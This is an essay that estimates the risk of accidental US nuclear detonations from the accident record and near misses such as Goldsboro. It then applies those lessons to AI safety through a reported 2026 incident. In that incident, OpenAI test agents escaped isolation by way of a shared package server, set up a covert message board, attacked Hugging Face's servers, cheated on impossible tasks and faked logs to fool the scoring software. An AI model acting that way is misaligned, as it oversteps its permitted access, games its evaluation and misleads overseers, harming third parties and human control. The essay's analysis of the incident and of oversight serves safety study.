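Carlson's 1959 study for Sandia put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in 100 million, excluding human error. If human error was ten times as important as the other causes, including it would raise the figure to about one in nine million. The estimate also appears to exclude crashes and fires, which make up most of the official accidents, because it covers only "spontaneous" detonations. It can hardly have been based on experience, since Stevens reports that Carlson found little data on past accidents,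 no deep understanding of what had happened in them, and no system for telling Sandia's engineers about new ones.

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) examined the human actions that these numbers left out. The study, written for RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that would keep a weapon from firing outside its intended use. Stevens credits it with helping to establish the military's screening program for people who handle nuclear weapons. Published accounts of the study describe these remedies but give no probabilities.

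By October 1961, Sandia's engineers were more guarded than the officials had been. Their safety report described equipment malfunctions as "never assumed to be negligible", according to the National Security Archive.

### No explosions in 32 accidents

The simplest way to test such claims is to suppose that every accident has the same probability, p, of causing a nuclear explosion, and that the accidents are independent. The highest risk that fits the record reasonably well then follows in four steps:

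1. The chance that one accident passes without a nuclear explosion is 1 − p.
2. The chance that all 32 do is (1 − p)³².
3. Set that chance at 5 percent, so that (1 − p)³² = 0.05.
4. The 32nd root of 0.05 is 0.911, so p = 1 − 0.911 = 0.089, or about 9 percent.

If the risk of a nuclear explosion had been above 9 percent per accident, the chance of seeing no explosions would have been less than one in 20. Statisticians call this 9 percent figure the 95 percent upper bound. The actual risk may be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

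The usual starting point for an estimate is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It adds one to the number of explosions and two to the number of accidents, which gives (0 + 1)/(32 + 2) = 1/34, or about 3 percent. This is the average risk if every value of p from zero to 100 percent was considered equally likely beforehand. That is an odd assumption about a device designed not to explode by accident, since it implies even odds of a nuclear explosion in the first crash. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1/66. With so few accidents, the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumption.

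The absence of a nuclear explosion in 32 accidents is weak evidence about the risk. If the risk was 5 percent per accident, the chance of no explosion was 0.95³², or about 19 percent. No explosion was almost certain if the risk was one in a million. A risk 50,000 times smaller therefore makes the same record only about five times as likely.

Even this overstates the evidence, because 16 of the 32 accidents involved no weapon with its core in place. The table repeats the calculation for the other 16, which include the disputed accident at Barksdale. Including it makes the weapons look slightly safer.

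| Calculation | All 32 accidents | 16 accidents with a possible core |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent upper bound | 8.9% | 17.1% |
| Laplace's estimate | 1/34, or 2.9% | 1/18, or 5.6% |
| Chance of a clean record if the risk is 20% | 0.08% | 2.8% |
| Chance of a clean record if the risk is 10% | 3.4% | 18.5% |
| Chance of a clean record if the risk is 5% | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Chance of a clean record if the risk is 1% | 72.5% | 85.1% |
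| Chance of a clean record if the risk is one in a million | 99.997% | 99.998% |

The record refutes the idea that a crashing bomber was likely to set off a nuclear explosion. Even with only 16 accidents, a risk of 20 percent or more per accident is hard to reconcile with the absence of a nuclear explosion. But the record barely helps distinguish a risk of 5 percent from a risk of one in a million. In the 1970s, after 15 relevant accidents, senior officials treated the absence of a detonation as a reason to postpone repairs to older bombs. If one such accident in 20 ended in a nuclear explosion, there would still be a 46 percent chance of 15 in a row without one.

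An analyst can have high confidence in the engineers and still estimate a risk far above the limit of one in a million that the Pentagon adopted in 1968. Suppose the analyst is 99 percent sure that the engineers are right and the risk of a nuclear explosion is one in a million per accident, but allows a 1 percent chance that it is 5 percent. After 16 accidents without an explosion, that 1 percent falls to about 0.44 percent. The average risk in the next accident is then 0.0044 × 0.05, or about one in 4,500. That is more than 200 times the Pentagon's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the engineers are wrong.

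Accidents alone could never have shown that weapons met the one-in-a-million limit, because bringing the upper bound down that far would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

### What the calculation hides

The accidents tested different protections, but the formula treats a hydrogen bomb falling from a broken aircraft and a torpedo in a sunken submarine as repetitions of one experiment. The high explosive is known to have detonated around an installed core in only three accidents, at Dyess, Palomares and Thule, which involved seven such detonations. Treated as seven independent tests of one-point safety, they give an upper bound of 35 percent on the chance that such a detonation causes a nuclear explosion. The true bound is higher, because bombs in the same crash shared a design and hit the ground in similar ways, so the tests were not fully independent. The designers'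 tests of one-point safety are much better evidence.

Counting weapons instead of accidents raises the same problem. The 16 relevant accidents involved about 30 weapons, and using that number would lower the upper bound from 17 percent to between 9 and 10 percent. But the five bombs aboard the B-58 that burned at Bunker Hill were in the same fire, so they do not count as five separate accidents.

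The official list is also incomplete. But a nuclear explosion would be very hard to hide, and unlike a general nuclear war, it would have left plenty of people to record it. Any missing accidents therefore almost certainly had no nuclear yield, and including them lowers the estimated risk per accident. With Maggelet and Oskins's total of about 66 accidents, the upper bound falls to 4.4 percent. With the 1,200 weapons that Sandia counted in significant incidents and accidents up to 1968, it falls to 0.25 percent. These wider counts include many milder mishaps, though, so the lower figures describe an average mishap rather than a bad crash.

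An annual figure avoids this problem because it does not require a list of accidents. With no explosion in the 31 years from 1950 to 1980, the upper bound on the rate is 3.0/31 per year, or about one explosion every ten years. That bound is consistent with both an excellent safety system and a very poor one.

Design changes also limit what the record can show. Engineers corrected some faults after accidents, so the risk in 1960 may have been well above the risk in 1980. None of the 32 accidents on the official record involved a weapon with the full modern system of strong and weak links, so any confidence in the safety of those newer weapons has to come from testing and analysis.

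### Near misses and the last barrier

To estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, analysts usually break it into steps that have happened. *What Are the Odds* (2018), an essay, considers an international crisis, a false alarm or accident, and a conventional war as separate paths to nuclear war. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) explains how probabilistic risk assessment applies a similar method to nuclear weapons. Analysts draw a tree of the component failures and human mistakes that could lead to a detonation, assign each a probability from tests or judgment, and combine the probabilities.

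Near misses are useful in this method because they show how often accidents come close to a nuclear explosion. In simplified form, the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion is the chance that every safety barrier before the last one fails, multiplied by the chance that the last one then fails too.

Goldsboro is the only one of the 16 relevant accidents in which a weapon is known to have had just one switch left to prevent a nuclear explosion. This gives a rough estimate of 1/16 for the probability that a relevant accident leaves a weapon in that state. With only one such case, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 percent to 30 percent.

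Nobody has published the second number, the chance that the arm/safe switch fails. The table starts from the roughly 30 faults a Sandia engineer mentioned and shows the effect of three invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the switch fails | Chance of an explosion per accident |
|---|---|---|
| 30 faults in 30,000 uses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 30 faults in 3,000 uses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,600 |
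| 30 faults in 30,000 uses, but 5 percent of break-ups also send current that closes the switch | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 310 |

The last row drops the assumption of independence. The chance that the switch fails becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 0.051, and nearly all of it comes from the break-up of the aircraft. Making the switch ten times as reliable in ordinary use would hardly change the result. The switch held at Goldsboro, but that does little to help us choose between the rows, since a single success is likely under all three.

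Rowan adds that analysts may leave out a scenario. She quotes the physicist Christopher Stubbs on "situations that we weren't clever enough to incorporate". One such situation occurred at Goldsboro, where the aircraft's break-up pulled the safing pins. Rowan also notes that the National Academies advised against relying on this method to improve security at American nuclear weapons sites.

Hellman argues in his work on nuclear war that even an estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. All three results in the table are far above one in a million. If one accident in 16 reaches the last switch, meeting that limit would require the switch to fail in no more than one in 62,500 of those accidents. A switch that ordinary aircraft current could close, and that had already operated by mistake dozens of times, was very unlikely to be that reliable. Goldsboro therefore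 supports the later judgment that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. The absence of a nuclear explosion alone could neither support nor refute that judgment.

Near misses can also count in the designers' favor. In a volume edited by James Scouras, Andrew Bennett identifies thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. If each had carried a 50 percent chance of detonation, the chance of avoiding one in all thirteen would have been one in 8,192, so most were probably not that close. If each had carried a 10 percent chance, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 25 percent, so the outcome would not have required remarkable luck.

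### Luck or design

The case for good design rests on engineering as well as on counting accidents. The Department of Defense emphasizes that no weapon gave even a partial nuclear yield "despite the very severe stresses" of these accidents, and engineers can explain why random damage rarely causes one. When the warhead at Ellsworth fell down its silo in 1964, for example, its safety devices blocked arming because the fall did not match the expected sequence. Such explanations justify a much lower estimate of the risk than Laplace's rule gives, because the rule ignores how a bomb works.

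The absence of a nuclear explosion can hide a fault in a weapon's protection. The official summary of the 1961 crash at Yuba City states that the safety devices "worked as designed", but the crash had bypassed part of one bomb's protection. Donnell, a Sandia engineer, treats the accidents less as proof of safety than as lessons in why weapons needed a more robust approach.

The National Security Archive's view that the world "has been lucky" is compatible with much of this. A country can be lucky to avoid a disaster even if the disaster was less likely than not. Suppose the expected number of nuclear explosions from accidents between 1950 and 1980 was 0.5. The chance of none would have been 61 percent, leaving a 39 percent chance of at least one, which no government could have defended. Good design may have kept the risk from being higher, but the country may still have needed luck to avoid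 an explosion.

Borrie retells Nassim Nicholas Taleb's story of a turkey that grows more confident every day the farmer feeds it, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. The comparison fits officials who relied on the number of years without an explosion. It is less fair to engineers who burned and crushed weapon parts to find out how the parts behaved, because those engineers were studying the causes of accidents.

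Some pessimists also claimed too much. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, whom Hellman quotes, wrote that "the laws of probability virtually guarantee" an accidental nuclear explosion some day. That is true if the yearly risk stays the same. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one explosion in a century is 63 percent. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the total chance never exceeds about 18 percent. Measures such as ending airborne alert can therefore reduce the chance that an explosion ever happens, as well as delay one.

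Stevens distrusted reassuring phrases such as "vanishingly small". He wrote that the public should realize the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". In the same list of principles, he said that once a weapon met the agreed safety limit, its designers should get no extra credit for making it safer.

Those two positions are hard to reconcile, because nobody can be sure that an unknowable risk is below a limit. Stevens could reply that engineers can test the parts. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the claim that one strong link fails no more than once in a thousand accidents. But if a single cause defeated both of a weapon's strong links in even one accident in 10,000, the real risk would be about a hundred times the limit. The possibility of such a cause is a good reason to value safety beyond the official limit.

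## What the record suggests for handling dangerous AI systems

Developers of advanced AI systems face a problem like the one Stevens described. They have to argue that a catastrophic failure is very unlikely, although none has happened and nobody can safely cause one as a test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes this as having to "prove the negative" and looks to aviation, medicine and nuclear power for standards of evidence. Many others have compared AI with nuclear technology, but they have rarely drawn on nuclear weapons accidents.

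### Who has drawn the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Weapons accidents are not among these topics. The works on domestic safety come closest, because they borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, including its systems for reporting incidents and near misses.

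Writers who discuss AI accidents usually take their examples from reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that teams using AI in high-stakes settings should work like high-reliability organizations. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger described ways an AI catastrophe could happen, including developers misjudging what a system could do or releasing it by accident. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew on Chernobyl and the *Challenger* to explain how organizations could cause AI disasters.

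*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It concedes that much of its evidence is ambiguous. The AI companies have lost safety researchers and revised their safety policies, but both would also happen in organizations that were learning under difficult conditions.

Unlike in most of those examples, the people in charge of nuclear weapons on alert worked in secret and thought a rival would gain if they slowed down. Both are true of AI companies to some degree, which is a reason to look at the weapons record too.

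### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running commands on their own. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. The agents found they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages.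 About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the scoring software to reject a code obtained by cheating, and they searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how that software worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

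### Protections that failed together

| Protection | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Agents could not reach outside systems | Agents sent requests through the package server, which had its own connection |
| Separate workspaces | Agents could not communicate | All the agents could write to the same package server |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Software would flag dangerous plans | OpenAI was not running it on these tests |
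| Safeguards from OpenAI's public products | Instructions and filters would discourage or block attacks | OpenAI left them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Staff on call | They could stop a test | They let an earlier test continue on 27 June |
| Limits set in the task | Agents would use only the intended flaw | Many agents recognized the attack as out of bounds and joined it, though some refused |

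The first two protections both depended on the package server, although they looked separate. The monitoring and the product safeguards were both missing because OpenAI had not extended all the protections it used elsewhere to its internal tests. The handlers at Minot made a similar mistake when they skipped checks on missiles they assumed were inert.

OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal. This is sound advice, but independence is harder to achieve with AI agents than in a bomb, because agents can search for a weakness that the controls share. The break-up of the aircraft at Goldsboro pulled out the safing pins by chance, whereas OpenAI's agents tried one route after another until they found the server that connected everything.

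### What people at OpenAI knew

The first warning signs came two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in an ordinary training exercise needed files from the internet but had no access, so it tried to reach it through the package server. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

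On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the package server as a message board and a way to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator control, so the staff rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. Agents reached the internet again within a day and set up a new board.

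OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, announced it on 16 July and reported it to the police. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company, according to Lawfare. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after an alert about its own network. It took nine days to connect its agents to the attack, compared with the day and a half the Air Force took to discover its mistake at Minot.

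OpenAI's first public statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on OpenAI's own network, but the statement left out how much the company had learned from Hugging Face. The later accounts are franker. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

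The decision of 27 June may look worse in hindsight than it was. To judge it fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server but did not yet understand how they were working together.

### Whether the safety test created the danger

OpenAI ran the test to help decide what safeguards its models needed, but the test itself created much of the risk. OpenAI had removed protections, given the agents a reason to attack software and let some of them run for days. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

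The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Partly for this reason, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". But the events of May happened in ordinary training, without a hacking test, so the test cannot be the whole explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

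The bomber over Thule is the closest nuclear parallel. It was there to make the warning system more reliable, but it also introduced a new way for that system to fail. The remedy was to keep watching the radar without carrying bombs. An AI company can likewise test a model's hacking ability on a network with no outside connection. Weapon designers similarly tested one-point safety at a test site, where an unexpected yield would not happen aboard an aircraft.

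### Early assurances and late discoveries

American officials based their 1958 assurances mostly on bombs without cores, just as sealed-pit weapons were replacing them. AI developers can make the same mistake if they rely on how earlier models behaved. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the agents ran, but the new agents combined flaws that nobody had known about.

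AI researchers are often more open about their doubts than those officials were. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, Navaie found that nine seriously discussed their limitations, but none cited an outside check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie classified the papers alone, but the pattern suggests that researchers now normally admit uncertainty without also having their claims independently checked.

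Sandia's fire tests revealed flaws in some nuclear weapons that had already been in service for years. The lesson that flaws surface years late does not fit the OpenAI case, where agents wrote the first known file to the package server on 20 April and the public report followed about four months later, on 26 August.

However, a short delay can do more damage in AI than in nuclear weapons, because developers may train the next model while the flaw is still there. A bad switch in one bomb affects later bombs only if engineers reuse the design. The model that led the July attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common during one of the training runs behind that model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

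Early reporting therefore matters, and so does the definition of what to report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies define incidents in advance and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. A narrow definition could exclude serious incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a severity scale whose middle levels depend heavily on whether an incident occurs in "production", meaning in a system already in use. OpenAI's tests harmed a real company but were not in production. The Pentagon's definition had a similar gap in 1962, when it excluded an incident in which a loose nut had armed four hydrogen bombs.

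### Reducing exposure

Ending airborne alert protected against every kind of accident on those flights, including kinds nobody had foreseen. Similarly, running fewer AI agents reduces the expected number of escapes, which is the number of agents multiplied by the chance that each one escapes.

Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping. About 20 will escape. If better safeguards make each escape 100 times less likely, the expected number falls to 0.2, but there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one agent escapes. One may be enough if it can tell the others how it got out. Using the same safeguards with only 200 agents reduces the chance of any escape to about 0.2 percent.

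After the incident, OpenAI reduced exposure in several ways. It blocked the test from running, shut down the family of models involved and locked away copies of the main one. It also paused some training of models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also added procedures, such as wider monitoring and clearer rules about whom to alert.

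OpenAI's pause will probably matter less than the end of airborne alert unless something permanent replaces the pause. The Air Force could stop the flights for good because missiles had taken over much of the bombers' role. OpenAI has no such substitute for training more capable models. It also expects other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and its pause does not reduce the risk from those models.

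Testers could make some reductions without losing much information. An impossible task reveals nothing about a model's hacking ability, and such tasks led to much of the July activity. But impossible tasks are hard to tell from tasks that no model has solved yet, which a dangerous new model might be the first to solve. Testers could set the unsolved tasks aside until someone has checked whether they can be solved, or give them only to agents with strict time limits.

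### Protection that does not depend on operators

Strong links and insensitive explosive protect a weapon even if its handlers make mistakes. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues for a similar principle in AI, drawing on the history of nuclear reactors. Engineers first added safety devices to hazardous reactor designs, then looked for inherently safe designs after disasters such as Chernobyl. The paper similarly proposes building human values into a model from the start of training instead of correcting the model afterwards.

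This is a reasonable goal, but AI has no equivalent of insensitive explosive yet. Engineers can measure the shock that sets off an explosive, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much persuasion or frustration makes a model break its rules. The hundredfold effect of ChatGPT's instructions and software shows that external safeguards can help a great deal, so developers would be unwise to neglect them while they look for a safer design.

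OpenAI has adopted a more modest version of the principle. When monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default on 27 June was to continue the test unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the Drell panel recommended for disputes about weapon safety. OpenAI also wants to automate shutdowns in severe cases.

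AI developers face a version of the "always/never" problem, because an agent must keep working on a hard task but give up before it does harm. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and asking for help. If it rewards this too generously, the models may abandon difficult tasks they could have solved, so developers will have to choose a balance, much as weapon designers did.

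### What outside reviewers could see

METR and Redwood's investigation shows how much reviewers depend on access. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

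The agreement limited them to the agents' behavior, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to read most of the records using one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

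They nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was less impressed, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American transport accidents. The commenter suggested that if companies would not grant this access, the law should require it for incidents above a set severity.

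Voluntary access is a weak basis for oversight, since the company under review decides which questions outsiders may ask. But a legal right does not guarantee access either. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a right to prompt access and still had eight requests refused in six months. Reviewers need people inside the organization to cooperate, and some way to compel them if they do not.

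The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the results. A log is useful only if the right people read it. During the Cold War, the Pentagon's list of nuclear mishaps never reached Sandia's leading safety engineers.

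Outside pressure may matter as much as any formal arrangement. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that some AI security experts had expected politicians to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The history of airborne alert partly supports this view, because the military ended the flights after a second crash on an ally's territory. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and a subpoena can obtain records that a voluntary review cannot.

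### How AI differs from a bomb

A nuclear weapon does nothing until the right signals reach it in the right way, and most damage makes it less likely to work. This is the main reason fires and crashes so rarely came close to causing a nuclear explosion. An AI agent is built to act, so it needs no accident to start it. Agents can also search for a way around a barrier, which a fire cannot do. When OpenAI blocked one route, agents found another within a day.

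AI is also much easier to copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model spreads cheaply once someone releases the files that contain it. Copies share the same faults. About 95 percent of the agents in the July attack ran on one model, so a weakness in that model could appear in hundreds of places at once.

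The accidents at Palomares and Thule both involved Mark 28 bombs, so the first was useful evidence about the second. Tests of an AI model may be much poorer evidence about its successor, because each new version can behave differently.

In other ways AI is easier to make safe. OpenAI could rerun its test with different safeguards and compare the results, whereas nobody could drop the Goldsboro bomb a thousand times to see how often its last switch held. OpenAI could also apply its current monitoring software to the records of the attack, and it concluded that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the software with knowledge of the incident, so it may do worse against a new kind of attack.

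Developers can also correct a software fault within days, whereas the Air Force had to withdraw its unmodified Mark 39 bombs until technicians had fitted each one with a new switch. But a quick correction works only on copies the developer controls, and it may fix the wrong thing, as OpenAI's rebuild of the package server did.

The records are less reliable than wreckage in one respect, because the agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions to fool the scoring software. Investigators at Goldsboro had to interpret a broken switch, but nobody had altered it to mislead them. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts they analyzed. Those fakes were small and obvious, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

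### Why the accident rate does not carry over

The official American record gives 0.54 accidents per 10,000 weapon-years. This rate has no meaning for AI, even as a rough guide.

One problem is that AI has no obvious unit of exposure equivalent to a weapon-year. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the July attack could count as one accident in 20,000 runs. It could also count as 700 agents taking part, or about one agent in 29. The first figure leaves out how many agents joined, and the second assumes that they acted independently, although they shared a model and a message board.

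The causes differ too. Most of the American accidents happened because aircraft crashed, burned or dropped things, and their frequency depended on fuel leaks, mid-air refueling and bomb racks. Those hazards don't indicate how often an AI agent will ignore its instructions. Even for nuclear weapons, the accident rate changed over time, falling steeply between the 1950s and the 1960s.

Navaie makes a similar argument about aviation, which aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI alignment lacks the long records, well-defined failures and stable conditions that make such a target meaningful. Models may also behave better when tested, which makes good results harder to interpret. Navaie would keep only the principle that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence of safety should be.

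A limit on acceptable risk is a different kind of number, because people choose it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern risk limits to the Cold War, observes that governments have not agreed on any for AI, and argues that choosing them requires democratic debate. Walske had to decide what "one in a million" referred to, and anyone setting a limit for AI would likewise have to decide whether it covered one agent, one model or everything a company runs.

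The nuclear cases can still serve as a reference class for how accidents develop. In most of the cases examined earlier, somebody already knew about the hazard. At Goldsboro, Thule and Minot, a backup failed for the same reason as what it backed up, or created a new danger. Someone planning for an AI accident should therefore expect that an employee will have seen a warning and that some protections will fail together, both of which happened at OpenAI.

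This evidence is biased because it comes from cases where something went wrong. Organizations also ignore many warnings without having an accident, and their backups may share weaknesses that nobody discovers. These cases can suggest where to look for trouble, but they cannot show how often a warning leads to disaster.

### The case that the analogy misleads

Hatz cites critics who object that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about its dangers. These are good reasons to doubt that an inspection agency for uranium could be copied for software. They matter less when comparing organizations, because a private company can mishandle a warning as easily as an air force can.

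Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ, since we also learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but if similarities and differences both count in the analogy's favor, no evidence could count against it. A better test is whether the nuclear comparison leads to a measure that people would not otherwise have considered.

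By that test the results are mixed. Computer security is a closer match than nuclear weapons accidents for how OpenAI's agents got out, and security engineers did not need to study Goldsboro to learn to separate networks. Managers could also have learned to take small warnings seriously from *Challenger* and Three Mile Island. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* adds that AI safety is already a recognized field with large teams inside the companies, which NASA, Boeing and the nuclear regulator lacked at a comparable stage.

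The weapons record offers a more distinctive lesson about choosing between improving a hazardous operation and doing less of it. A company that treats the July incident only as a security failure will look for stronger security controls. If it also considered the history of airborne alert, it would ask whether it needed to run so many agents, for so long, with so few safeguards.
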